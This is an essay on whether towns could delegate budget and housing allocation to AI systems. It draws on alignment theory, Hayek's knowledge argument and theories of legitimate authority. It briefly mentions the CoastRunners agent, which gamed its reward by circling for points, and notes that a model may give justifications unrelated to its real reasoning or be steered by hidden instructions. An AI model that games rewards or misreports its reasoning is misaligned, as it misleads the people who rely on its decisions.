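# Delegating political resource allocation to AI and inferring what people intend

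## Defining the decision and the wishes it should serve

Governments allocate scarce resources such as social housing, care home places, grants and contracts, and they decide which streets to repair first. Councils and officials have long made these decisions, and software now helps with some of them. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, gives housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and food donations as examples. Deciding whether AI systems should take over more of this work requires two bodies of thought that are rarely combined. Political theorists ask who may make decisions that bind other people, while computer scientists and philosophers of AI ask how a machine could infer what people want when they leave most of it unsaid.

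A political allocation is a binding public decision about who receives scarce resources and who goes without. The political scientist David Easton called a policy authoritative, or binding, when the people it affects think they must or ought to obey it, whether from conviction, habit or fear. Rasmussen (1970), in *Some Comments on the Concept of the Political System*, concluded that if acceptance is the test, the decider's office does not matter, a consequence Easton himself seems to have avoided. The medieval church made authoritative allocations, and so do employers and trade unions when they settle wages for a whole country. By the same test, a computer-generated ranking is a political allocation once officials and applicants treat it as settled, even if it is legally only advice. The test identifies the decisions people in fact obey, but does not establish whether anyone had the right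 to make them.

### A town with €500,000

For example, a hypothetical town has 1,000 residents and €500,000 to spend. It uses participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects a public budget should fund. Each resident may approve as many projects as they like.

| Project | Cost | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pool repair | €300,000 | 600 |
| Roads | €200,000 | 550 |
| Library | €100,000 | 400 |
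| Youth centre | €150,000 | 250 |
| Wheelchair ramps | €30,000 | 150 |

Six hundred residents approve the pool on their ballots. Of those, 550 also approve the roads, and the other 50 approve only the pool. Another 250 residents approve the youth centre and the library, and the last 150 approve the ramps and the library.

All five projects together cost €780,000, so at least €280,000 worth of them must go unfunded. Choosing among them requires an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one collective decision, and people dispute the rules as well as the projects. The decision also binds the people whose preferred projects lose. If the ramps aren't funded, the 150 residents who wanted them still pay the same local taxes as everyone else and still have to manage the kerbs without ramps.

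The ballots are also less informative than they look, because they record approvals without reasons. An approval is a stated preference, which is what a person says he or she wants when asked. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, separates conflict from disagreement. Two people who both reach for the last biscuit are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks that he or she *ought* to have it. A resident who approves the pool because she swims is in conflict with one who approves the library because he reads. A third, who approves the pool because she thinks every child in the town should learn to swim, is making a claim about what the town ought to do, which others can dispute. The ballots don't distinguish her claim from the other two residents' personal wants.

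### Why a budget differs from a schedule

Computer science has long studied how to allocate scarce resources. Das mentions a standard topic in operating-systems courses, scheduling jobs on a computer that many users share. The operator sets a goal, such as the shortest average wait, and people can then settle any disagreement about the best schedule by computing it.

Berlin (1969) wrote in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means. These questions are technical and "capable of being settled by experts or machines", whereas political questions arise when people disagree about ends.

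People who agree on the facts can still disagree about who should get a scarce resource. Suppose that the town can build only one ramp this year and that three residents need it. Suppose also, generously, that a single score from 0 to 10 captures how well each of them lives. With the ramp, Ana would go from 1 to 3, Bruno from 4 to 9, and Carla from 8 to 10. If the town puts the greatest need first, it builds Ana's ramp. If it wants the largest improvement, it builds Bruno's, and if it favours whoever will be best off afterwards, it builds Carla's. A more accurate score would not settle which principle the town should use. Das takes these three principles from the political theorist Jon Elster, who studied how institutions ration things, and finds all three in use. Much of the American homelessness system goes by need, battlefield triage by improvement, and some selective schools by the best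 final result.

Societies do not always choose the principle that yields the best total. Das points to waiting lists for organs from deceased donors, where doctors commonly put sicker patients first even though transplanting healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall. His reason is that people should not come to feel that society could abandon them, a concern that a patient's score does not include.

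Most of a budget is still technical, which leaves a good deal for software to do. Engineers can say which road surface lasts longest, and accountants can check whether €30,000 covers the ramps. But the line between means and ends is less clear than Berlin's sentence suggests. Laying the most durable surface may close the high street for six weeks, so whoever chooses it is also deciding which shopkeepers lose money.

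The town has to set a budget each year even though its residents disagree, because without one the pool stays shut. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose work Latham-Gambi examines, uses the term "circumstances of politics" for situations in which people feel the need for a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Philosophers who disagree about the nature of justice can leave the question unresolved.

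### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a system authority over a decision, and it comes in degrees. A system that *advises* describes possible budgets and their consequences, and the council writes its own. A system that *proposes* puts forward one complete budget, which takes effect only if the council adopts it. A system that *decides subject to veto* issues a budget that takes effect unless the council blocks it within, say, fourteen days. A system that *decides alone* issues a budget, and the town carries it out.

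The middle two options look similar, but a proposal lapses if the councillors do nothing, whereas a decision subject to veto takes effect.

Engineers have used such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a nine-level version for aviation, and the four degrees map onto it fairly easily. At levels 2 and 3 the computer suggests alternatives or ranks them. Both are advice, though a ranking already influences the person who reads it. At levels 4 and 5 the computer recommends one course and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it informs anyone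 afterwards.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that a more capable system need not have more autonomy. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, could handle the same request for research on the economic impact of generative AI at five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent only offers search queries and summaries. At the third, the agent plans and does the research itself and consults the user about direction. At the fourth, it stops only for approval in risky situations, and at the top the user can only watch. The designer chooses the level, so evidence that a system draws up excellent budgets would not by itself settle how much authority the town should give it.

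Their framework was not designed for government, and it has a gap when applied there. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which in the town might be the treasurer. The scale does not account for the 1,000 residents whom the budget binds, so a system could defer to the treasurer at every step while the residents had no say. Labels are not much help either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several current scales, and "consultant" means the AI on one and the human on another. A public title is even less informative. Albania has an AI "minister", but the word alone does not show which of the four degrees applies.

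### One request, six things to serve

A system that is supposed to serve people needs an account of what serving them means, however much authority it has. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) gives the standard classification of six things a designer could align an AI system with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel mainly has one person and one machine in mind, so it makes sense to start with one resident.

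Marta is 71 and is one of the 50 who approve only the pool. The town gives each resident an AI assistant that may file one request with the council on their behalf. Marta types, "Get the pool open by June."

An assistant that serves her *instruction* asks the council to unlock the gates by 1 June. The council could comply while the main basin is still drained. Gabriel describes a real case of the same kind, in which an agent learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles collecting points, and never finished the race.

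Her *intention* is what she is trying to achieve with the request, which her words may not state. Marta is trying to swim again this summer. An assistant that understands this files for the €300,000 repair and accepts a July opening if June is impossible. Gabriel supports research on closing the gap between instruction and intention, but warns that this may require understanding the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. He also thinks closing the gap is not enough, because a clear intention can rest on a mistake or aim at harm.

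Her *revealed preference* is what her choices suggest she wants, given an assumption about how she chooses. Marta borrows books every week but bought only three pool tickets in the year before the pool closed, so the assistant files for the library. This inference is shaky because many different goals would make the same behaviour the best choice, a problem Gabriel calls "degeneracy", following Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Marta may go to the library for the novels, the company or the heating. Choices also depend on what was available. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little, so a system that learns from their behaviour can mistake the effects of deprivation for what they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that, for reasons like these, revealed preferences are not enough.

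Suppose Marta doesn't know that the bus company will drop the route to her clinic unless the town mends the road. If she learned this and thought it over for a week, she would put the roads first. Her *considered preference* is what she would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them. Gabriel calls this an "informed preference". An assistant serving that preference would file for the roads. But nobody can observe such a preference directly, so the assistant has to correct the wishes it does observe, and somebody has to choose the correction. Gabriel adds that a fully informed person who reasons soundly could still want to harm themselves or others.

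Her *interest* is what is objectively best for her. Marta asked for a pool, but she has fallen twice at the kerb outside her flat, and a ramp there would do more for her health than anything else on the list. An assistant serving her interest therefore files for the ramps. Gabriel finds the goal of serving people's interests more promising than it may first appear, because people disagree less about the elements of a good life (health, shelter, education, company) than about which ends are rational. Still, even if something would benefit Marta, she is not necessarily entitled to it ahead of her neighbours.

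The last possibility is that the assistant follows Marta's *values*. For Gabriel, a system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Marta believes that public money should go first to those who have least, so the assistant files for the youth centre, which would stand in the poorest district. But if society's definition counts instead of hers, and the town's charter gives priority to disabled access, the assistant files for the ramps again.

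A single sentence from a resident has now justified an unlocked gate and each of the five projects. The details were chosen to make these six interpretations lead to different results, and for many everyday requests several of them would lead to the same one. Even if a designer never chooses between the interpretations, the resulting system still serves one of them or some mixture.

Gabriel himself proposes combining them through principles that let people direct the system within limits that protect others, much as Mill's harm principle leaves people free until they harm somebody. Critics have found his account of values too loose to build on. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes that values are the criteria a person uses in choosing, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. One can ask Marta about these criteria, starting from a choice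 she made. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and a poor final target. Marta's approval of the pool would then be a reason to ask why she approves. If it is because swimming keeps her mobile, the ramp outside her door may matter to her for the same reason.

None of this shows how to decide for the whole town rather than for Marta alone. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has concentrated on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator, and that a society has to agree on its principles collectively to prevent some people from simply imposing their views on the rest. Even an assistant that knew exactly what all 1,000 residents wanted would have only €500,000 to spend on wishes costing €780,000. Gabriel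 insists that facts about what people choose or believe cannot by themselves establish what ought to happen, and he asks who has the right to pick the principles that are also needed.

The town therefore needs to answer two independent questions before it hands over any part of its budget: whether the system may decide, and whether it can know what the residents meant.

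## Judging whether a system could know enough to allocate well

Residents have few ways to say what they want from a public budget, which is one reason to involve AI in it. In a council election with two parties, each voter can give only one of two answers. The town's approval ballot allows more, since five projects make 2⁵ = 32 possible ballots, but Marta can't use it to explain that she swims because it keeps her mobile.

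Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), calls this kind of restriction a "lossy bottleneck". He and the AI researcher Tantum Collins took the term from information theory, where a lossy channel loses part of the message. His example is a restaurant menu. A diner and a chef could talk at length and arrive at a dish that suits the diner's tastes and can be made from what is in the kitchen. An ordinary restaurant can't do this at every table, so it prints a few dozen dishes and the diner picks the closest match. Schneier thinks AI could remove the need for the menu by keeping detailed records of what people want and what suppliers can make.

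The second record matters as much as the first. Six hundred residents approved a €300,000 pool repair. If a system could read a page written by each of them, it might find that 200 mainly want swimming lessons for their children, and that a weekly bus to lessons at the next town's pool would cost a tenth as much. The ballot can't show this because the bus wasn't one of the options.

### Taking the bundle apart

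Elections also lose information by packaging many policies together. Suppose five people vote in a town with two parties. The Builders promise a car park, a skate park and longer library hours, and the Savers promise none of them. Each person votes for the party they agree with on more of the three proposals.

| Voter | Car park | Skate park | Library hours | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Builders |
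| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Builders |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Builders |
| 4 | No | No | No | Savers |
| 5 | No | No | No | Savers |

The Builders win by three votes to two and carry out their programme, although three of the five voters opposed each item in it. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Voting on each policy separately, which is called unbundling, would avoid it.

Few people have time to study hundreds of proposals a year, but AI could help. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each piece of legislation as its owner would, with the owner deciding how much freedom it gets. Lavi traces the idea to earlier work, including a 2024 paper on "augmented democracy" by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, César Hidalgo and a colleague. In their design, each citizen controls a separate agent that could vote on the citizen's behalf, instead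 of a single AI politician listening to everyone.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, adds that most ballot measures are yes-or-no votes on a fixed text. A popular idea can fail because its wording is slightly off, and its supporters may wait years to try again. AI agents that knew their owners' views could respond to many variants of a proposal, as often as the government asked.

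Supporters of unbundling tend to overlook that projects approved separately can together cost more than the budget allows. If 501 residents had approved each of the town's five projects, separate majority votes would have committed the town to spending €780,000 when it had €500,000. A party's manifesto has to fit the budget, or at least its opponents have a reason to point out that it doesn't. So a system that unbundles the projects must then choose a combination of them that the town can afford.

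All these proposals assume that agents represent their owners accurately, but how well a digital twin can predict a citizen's choices is an empirical question. Schneier calls the political version science fiction, and warns about privacy and about letting AI systems work out what to do without human deliberation. Even if the agents worked perfectly and the town knew what its residents wanted, it would still need to know what residents would have to give up for each use of its money. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could know that.

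### Prices and the planner

The argument began with socialism. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) considered a state that owns all the means of production. He granted that its officials might know exactly which goods people needed most, but argued that they would also need a way to value the means of production.

Mises's example is a new railway. Building it uses up labour, iron, coal and machines, and running it saves other labour and coal by making transport cheaper. Finding out whether the savings exceed the costs requires a common unit, because nobody can subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work. In a market economy both have prices, which reflect what other people would give to use the same iron or workers for something else. He argued that such prices form only when separate owners buy and sell. If the state owns all the iron, nobody trades it, so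 it has no price, and officials can order the railway but can't tell whether it was worth building.

This goes to a weak spot in the bottleneck argument. Perfect knowledge of everyone's wishes would supply only what Mises had already conceded.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange agreed that planners need prices but argued that they could find them without a market in capital goods. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes his scheme, in which a planning board announces prices and corrects them by trial and error, without asking buyers why they want the goods. For example, if the board prices steel at 10 a tonne, and factories order 120 tonnes while mills offer only 100, it raises the price to 11. If factories then order 110 tonnes and mills offer the same amount, supply meets demand and the board keeps the price.

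Nearly thirty years later, when electronic computers had arrived, Lange thought his own scheme was old-fashioned. He said a computer could solve the equations in under a second, and described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. But he thought some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against what people later bought.

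He seems to have won the narrow argument about computing. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper in favour of planning in physical quantities, reports that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. But it also calls the objection that the planner would not know *what* to compute "still very valid".

### Hayek's argument

That objection comes from Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. His argument runs roughly as follows.

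1. If one mind had all the relevant facts, everyone's preferences and a full list of the available means, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic.
2. No mind has them. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and it sits in fragments with different people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle.
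3. These circumstances change all the time. A factory keeps its costs down through small daily adjustments, such as turning to supplier B when supplier A fails to deliver.
4. A central authority would have to receive this knowledge as statistics. To produce statistics, people lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may decide the case.
5. So the decisions that depend on such knowledge should rest with the "man on the spot", who has it.
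6. He also needs to know how his decision fits with everyone else's. Prices give him that in very few words.

Hayek explains the last point with tin. In his example, tin becomes scarcer because either a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. People who use tin don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less of it, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

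Later writers usually describe the knowledge Hayek had in mind as tacit, meaning that its holder can't easily put it into words. The 1945 essay doesn't use that term, and its claim about statistics is narrower. The essay also only hints that some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose, an idea Hayek developed in later work on competition as a process of discovery. Both additions make the argument harder to answer by pointing to computers, so they are best kept separate from the original.

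*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) finds in Hayek a diagnosis, that the knowledge society needs is scattered among its members, and an institutional claim, that decisions must therefore be decentralised. AI might weaken the inference from the first to the second. If someone could easily gather the scattered knowledge, the fact that it is scattered today would no longer be a reason to decentralise decisions.

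### What more computing power changes

A faster computer helps with the logic in the first step, which Hayek set aside as the easy part. Unlike the computers Lange had in mind, modern AI can also collect and interpret what people know.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the fullest case that this undermines Hayek's argument. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that analysts at Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from detailed sales data. AI systems trained on recordings of experts at work also pick up know-how that the experts never wrote down.

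Their formal model concerns a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain. They use it to work out who should own the cafés, given that owners work harder to improve what they own. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party according to what it adds, on average, to the groups it could join. The answer depends on two numbers, λ and α. λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. α is the share of her effort's value that she could still obtain if she ran her own café without headquarters.

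Write *v* for the extra value that her effort creates when she works with headquarters and one café. Her incentive under central ownership includes a term λ*v*/6. Under local ownership the corresponding terms are *v*/6 + α*v*/2, because she could walk away and keep part of the value. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

In this version of the model, central ownership never weakens headquarters' incentive, so the condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to raise the return on her effort by more than 60 per cent.

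Brynjolfsson and Hitzig incorporate Hayek's point by adding local knowledge that only the manager can hold. A café is worthless to anyone who doesn't know its customers, so headquarters gains nothing from owning the building, and the managers should own their cafés whatever the value of λ. When AI turns that knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the condition above applies again. They predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this.

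This is persuasive as a model of firms, but the whole result depends on knowledge flowing towards the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the chapter, Goldfarb objects that it could as easily flow outwards. Much of a café chain's unwritten expertise, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI gave the manager that expertise, she might not need headquarters at all. In the town, a residents' group with a good AI system could design and cost its own ramp, which used to require the council's engineers. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of the firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He seems right, because a town cannot reward its residents with a share of the proceeds as a firm can reward its managers.

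However, the model implies that a government could lose local knowledge by taking decisions away from the people who gather it. The café manager learns her neighbourhood's tastes partly because she can use what she learns. Hayek similarly wrote that people's local knowledge is useful only if they make the decision themselves or it is made with their "active coöperation". If the town let a system make every decision about its parks, the park keeper might stop walking round after rain to see where the water collects. The system would then lack that knowledge, even with excellent access to everything the keeper knew.

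### What it leaves standing

Hayek's complaint about statistics has lost some of its force. A table with a row for "kerbs in poor condition" loses the differences between kerbs, but a language model can read a resident's own account of the one outside number 14, which floods whenever the drain blocks. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work* infers from Hayek's remark that such knowledge cannot enter into statistics that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. This inference is too hasty, because prose isn't statistics, and a million such accounts can now be read without anyone first sorting them into categories. The column raises a stronger objection when it asks whether markets will go on using information in a decentralised way if a few very large companies control the AI, since the real alternative to a central planner may then not be Hayek's scattered decision-makers.

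Knowledge that nobody writes down is harder for a system to obtain. A home carer may know that one of her clients eats only if somebody sits with him. She might never report this, because no form has a place for it and she doesn't think of it as information. Sensors and recordings could capture part of what she knows, but her client may not accept the loss of privacy.

People also have reasons to report falsely. If the town funds whichever street has the worst complaints, residents will learn to complain more. In a simulation, Fernández Salguero tested a rule that fined exaggerated reports, and exaggerating left people worse off on average. He cautions that this shows only that these fines deterred this kind of exaggeration. It doesn't show that honesty would be everyone's best policy, or that groups couldn't gain by lying together. More computing power might help the town detect some lies,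 but it would equally help residents write more convincing ones.

Keeping up with change is partly a matter of speed, and a system could update its estimates every night where a council meets once a month. But each update can use only what somebody has recorded since the last one, and the rest of the system's knowledge is about the past. In *Human Action*, Mises asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a socialist director in 1949. A model trained on ten years of library loans has the same problem in the year a new housing estate fills up with young families.

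People form the last kind of knowledge only by choosing. If asked how many weeks of swimming she would give up for a ramp, Marta may have no answer, because she has never faced that choice. She would work one out if she had to, perhaps after talking to a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. AI Frontiers, though hopeful about political proxies, concedes that people create their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than holding them ready-made for an AI to find. Allocations can create wants too. Lange noticed that the television industry had produced the demand for television sets, and reopening a pool would make some people want to swim.

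However much a system reads, it can't learn a preference that a person hasn't formed yet. It can predict what Marta would decide, or it can ask her and wait for her decision. If it asks, she does part of the allocating, which is roughly what Hayek wanted.

Simulations haven't settled the matter, because the programmer has to decide in advance what the planner knows. Fernández Salguero's own benchmark has this limitation, which he acknowledges. He generated artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, and compared a computational planner with a simulated market and with a "meta-market" that had stronger trading and hedging. He measured loss by adding up eleven kinds, including unmet essential demand, inequality and administrative cost. In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market. The gap was about the same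 in five further economies.

The planner saw demand only with errors, which was fair. But it also received the complete table of how much each industry needs from every other, which the market's firms did not use. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of sectors had no firms, so the market could not serve them. The simulation assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. It represented innovation as a penalty term, so neither side could discover a new product. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not show whether real planning would outperform real markets. The benchmark does show how a planner performs when it is given most of the knowledge that Hayek said it could not get.

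### Why a town budget is not an economy

Mises and Hayek were attacking plans for entire economies, and much of their case doesn't carry over to a town with €500,000.

First, the town has far fewer options than Mises's socialist state. Its five projects can form 32 packages, 23 of which cost €500,000 or less, and the treasurer could list them on one sheet of paper. The socialist state's officials would have had to direct thousands of connected factories, most of them making things for other factories.

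The town also has a market around it. Mises said that state and municipal enterprises can calculate because they buy materials at market prices and can copy improvements from private firms. When the council reads that the ramps cost €30,000, the figure already reflects what other builders would pay for the same concrete and labour. If a cement works closes on the other side of the country, the quoted price goes up, and nobody in the town has to find out why. So the scattered knowledge about costs reaches the council, or its AI system, without either having to collect it.

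The market is much less help with benefits. The pool sells tickets, but nobody pays to use a ramp or a quiet reading room. Mises recognized such goods, giving the example of a waterworks that would spoil a beautiful waterfall, whose beauty enters the accounts only through lost tourism. He thought this made little practical difference, because people can weigh beauty or health directly once they see clearly how highly they value them. That may be true of one person, but the town's 1,000 people value these things differently, and as the ramp example with Ana, Bruno and Carla showed, full information about the consequences isn't enough to decide whose need comes first.

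A market lets people avoid most of that dispute. The swimmer spends her money on swimming, the reader buys novels, and they needn't agree about which is better. The town has a single budget for shared facilities, so it has to reach one answer for everybody. It also gets weaker signals afterwards, because a public pool that nobody wants may stay open for years on taxes, while a private one would lose money and close.

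These differences apply to councillors as much as to software. Nine councillors in a town hall are also a central authority. They have no price for a ramp either, they know only some of the streets, and they can't read 1,000 pages before Thursday's meeting. Hayek's argument therefore gives the town a reason to ask, for each decision, whether anyone at the centre should make it, but no reason to prefer its council to an AI system as the central decision-maker. Decisions can also be spread out without a market. Fernández Salguero points to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that many partly independent bodies can govern shared resources together, each with its own local rules and monitoring.

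### Where the objection bites hardest

The knowledge objection is weak for decisions such as which roads to resurface first. Engineers can measure the cracks, the surface changes slowly, and contractors quote a price. If residents object to the result, they are more likely to dispute the goal than the data.

Social housing is harder because an applicant's file records her income and family size but may not record that a flat two streets from her mother would let her take a night job. Still, she knows this and can explain it if asked, and her circumstances will probably be much the same next month. A system that reads free text could do better than a points table if applicants can tell it what the form left out.

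The objection is strongest where the relevant facts are local, short-lived and unrecorded, and where the people concerned can't readily supply them. Personal care is the clearest case. How many hours a frail man needs this week depends on how he slept and whether his daughter is away, and he may be unable to say. Relief after a flood is similar, because the list of who needs a pump goes out of date within hours. The objection is also strong for grants to untried projects, because the relevant knowledge doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what a new kind of youth club is worth until some teenagers have been to it.

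For home care, a town could follow Hayek's advice by setting the total budget centrally and leaving the weekly hours to the carers. But Hayek saw that people on the spot also need to know what is happening elsewhere, and he relied on prices to convey this. Free care hours have no price, so a carer deciding whether to stay an extra hour can't tell whether someone across town needs that hour more. An AI system that read every carer's notes could give her that information, and she could still decide herself.

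## Judging who is entitled to decide

A system could allocate the town's €500,000 better than the council does and still have no right to do so. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) uses a thought experiment to separate the quality of decisions from the right to make them. A society builds an AI called Landru that draws on data from the whole population and gives everyone's views equal weight. It can change policy as soon as opinion changes, without waiting for an election, and people generally agree that its policies are far better than their politicians' were. Slater asks whether a society that let Landru decide all its policy would lack anything.

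### The case for letting it decide

Landru would remove some familiar faults of elected government. One, which Slater takes from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, is "capture": rich interests find it worth paying to influence a powerful politician because the politician stays useful for years. Even a small-town councillor whose brother resurfaces roads has a private reason to prefer the roads to the ramps. Software has no relatives to favour and never stands for re-election. It can also apply the same criteria to every housing application, whereas an official may have grown tired by the four-hundredth.

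That consistency isn't guaranteed, though. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that a large language model (LLM) may give quite different results if its random settings change, so a council that asked twice might get two different budgets. A model that errs in the same way every time is no better, because it can repeat the same bias in every case it handles, whereas the biases of many officials partly cancel out.

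But suppose the designers have fixed all this. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that good decisions can then justify authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that the normal way to justify authority over a person is to show that she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority's directives than by deciding for herself what to do. His model is an arbitrator, who decides on the basis of the parties' own reasons. The parties then act on the decision and don't reopen the case.

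Raz's test does not require the arbitrator to be elected or human, and the road example fits it well. Every resident has a reason to want the most dangerous road repaired first, but each mainly knows their own street. If a system ranks the roads more accurately than residents can, they do better by accepting its ranking than by campaigning for their own streets.

Under this test, an authority can be legitimate for some people and some matters but not others. A resident who is a highway engineer may have no reason to defer to the authority on road surfaces, even if her neighbours do. Raz also recognised that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Few people would want an expert to choose their friends, however good the expert's record. Much of the dispute about AI and public budgets is over whether budgeting is such a matter.

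Another philosopher, David Estlund, argues that knowing better than other people doesn't entitle someone to be in charge of them. Marta's doctor knows better than she does what she should eat, but he has no right to choose her lunch. Raz's defenders can answer that Marta's lunch affects only Marta, while a town has to settle on one budget for everybody. That is a good answer when residents share a goal, such as making dangerous roads safer. But if they disagree about whether the neediest should come first, they will also disagree about whether the system is following the right reasons, and so about whether it passes the test.

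### Authorising what nobody understands

Slater thinks that Landru's society lacks authorisation. He compares it to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. He suggests this is because people value autonomy. He follows the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and are responsible for the shape of their lives. Slater extends this to groups, so a public that just gets its policies from Landru is not the author of its own affairs.

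Slater doesn't ask for a vote on every policy, but a single referendum that hands everything over for good would not be enough, because autonomy is a matter of how people live over a long period. The public must also have some idea of what it is authorising, because people can hardly be responsible for decisions they know nothing about. An AI that drafts policy would therefore have to show why it chose its proposals over the alternatives. Slater requires only that some citizens be able to follow this explanation, since they can explain it to the others.

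The philosopher John Danaher had raised a related worry a decade earlier in *The threat of algocracy* (2016). He argues that as public bodies rely more on algorithms, they may create procedures that leave people little room to take part. He models the threat on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Like reliance on algorithms, epistocracy is tempting because it promises better decisions. Danaher considers both resisting and accommodating algorithmic systems, and doubts that either would work without endangering other things people value about deciding together.

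One reply is that citizens already live under many rules they don't understand. Few residents could explain how central government calculates its grant to their town. Slater's standard allows for this, and a system allocating a small budget could meet it easily. The town has only 23 affordable packages, so the system could publish its criteria and its score for each one. Anyone with a spreadsheet could then check that the criteria select the winner. That check is important because a language model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

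It is harder to say how often the public must give its authority, and Slater deliberately leaves the required frequency and detail open. His argument therefore excludes little beyond permanent or unexplained delegation. He accepts that voting for representatives can count as authorisation. If a council election every four years authorises budgets that no candidate mentioned, a vote every four years on whether to keep the system might seem to authorise its budgets too. The comparison with the employer also does not hold for a group. The employer is one person, and she would give her authority by asking for a desk. If 600 of 1,000 residents vote to adopt the system, the other 400 have not given theirs in that sense.

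### What the losers need

Lazar and Manuali are especially concerned with people in that position. They assess projects that use language models in democratic decisions against six values. *Equality* means that all citizens have the same right to help control public power, and *authorisation* means that those who use that power act on citizens' behalf and answer to them. *Participation* is the chance to exercise civic virtue. *Conciliation* allows people with competing interests to live together. *Transformation* is the change in people's views that comes from dealing with one another, and *collective intelligence* is a group's ability to make better decisions by pooling what its members know.

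They find four uses of language models in the projects, with mixed results.

| Use of a language model | Possible benefit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising public comments | Officials can take in far more of them | The summary may omit a rare but important comment |
| Combining views into one proposal | It may find a compromise nobody had suggested | Nobody can inspect or repeat the method |
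| Standing in for a voter | It may follow her views more closely than a politician does | She never meets her opponents or reconsiders |
| Running a discussion | Online groups can do without a human moderator | Willing citizens are scarcer than moderators |

Lazar and Manuali's case is strongest on conciliation. After a majority vote, the losers have watched the procedure and can count the votes themselves, which gives them a reason to accept the result. If a language model chooses the budget, a resident in the minority can't repeat the calculation or rule out that somebody steered the model with hidden instructions. Lazar and Manuali hold that a procedure for settling competing claims must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They think language models fail this standard now and arguably always will. They would keep the models out of formal decisions and use them to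 help citizens find information, understand it in their own language and talk to one another.

Some of their evidence is ageing. They surveyed the projects in mid-2024, and their examples of poor summaries come from even older models, including one attempt that subtly changed the meaning of comments sent to an American government agency. But the point about conciliation still holds, because even a model that summarised perfectly could be impossible for a loser to inspect.

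However, it applies only where the model itself makes the choice. Suppose the town's software follows a one-line rule and funds projects in order of approvals until the money runs out. The pool and the roads would take all €500,000, and the 400 residents who approved neither would get nothing. They could see exactly why, which would be harder if nine councillors had struck a private bargain. But seeing how they lost would not make the rule fair to them. Lazar and Manuali note that a majority vote gives weaker reasons to a minority that keeps losing.

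### Answering for mistakes

If an official wrongly refuses someone a flat, that person can demand an explanation and voters can punish whoever was in charge, but nobody can dismiss or shame software. The obvious reply is that the town should hold the council responsible, as it would if the council hired a builder and the bridge fell down.

This works well enough for compensation, but less well for blame. A treasurer who follows a system that has been right for nine years and is wrong in the tenth can say that anyone would have trusted it. If she overrules it and is wrong, she has no such excuse, so officials may learn to defer under a rule that holds them responsible. In Slater's story, one politician departs from Landru's advice with bad results. The citizens are outraged and may then demand that the society always follow Landru.

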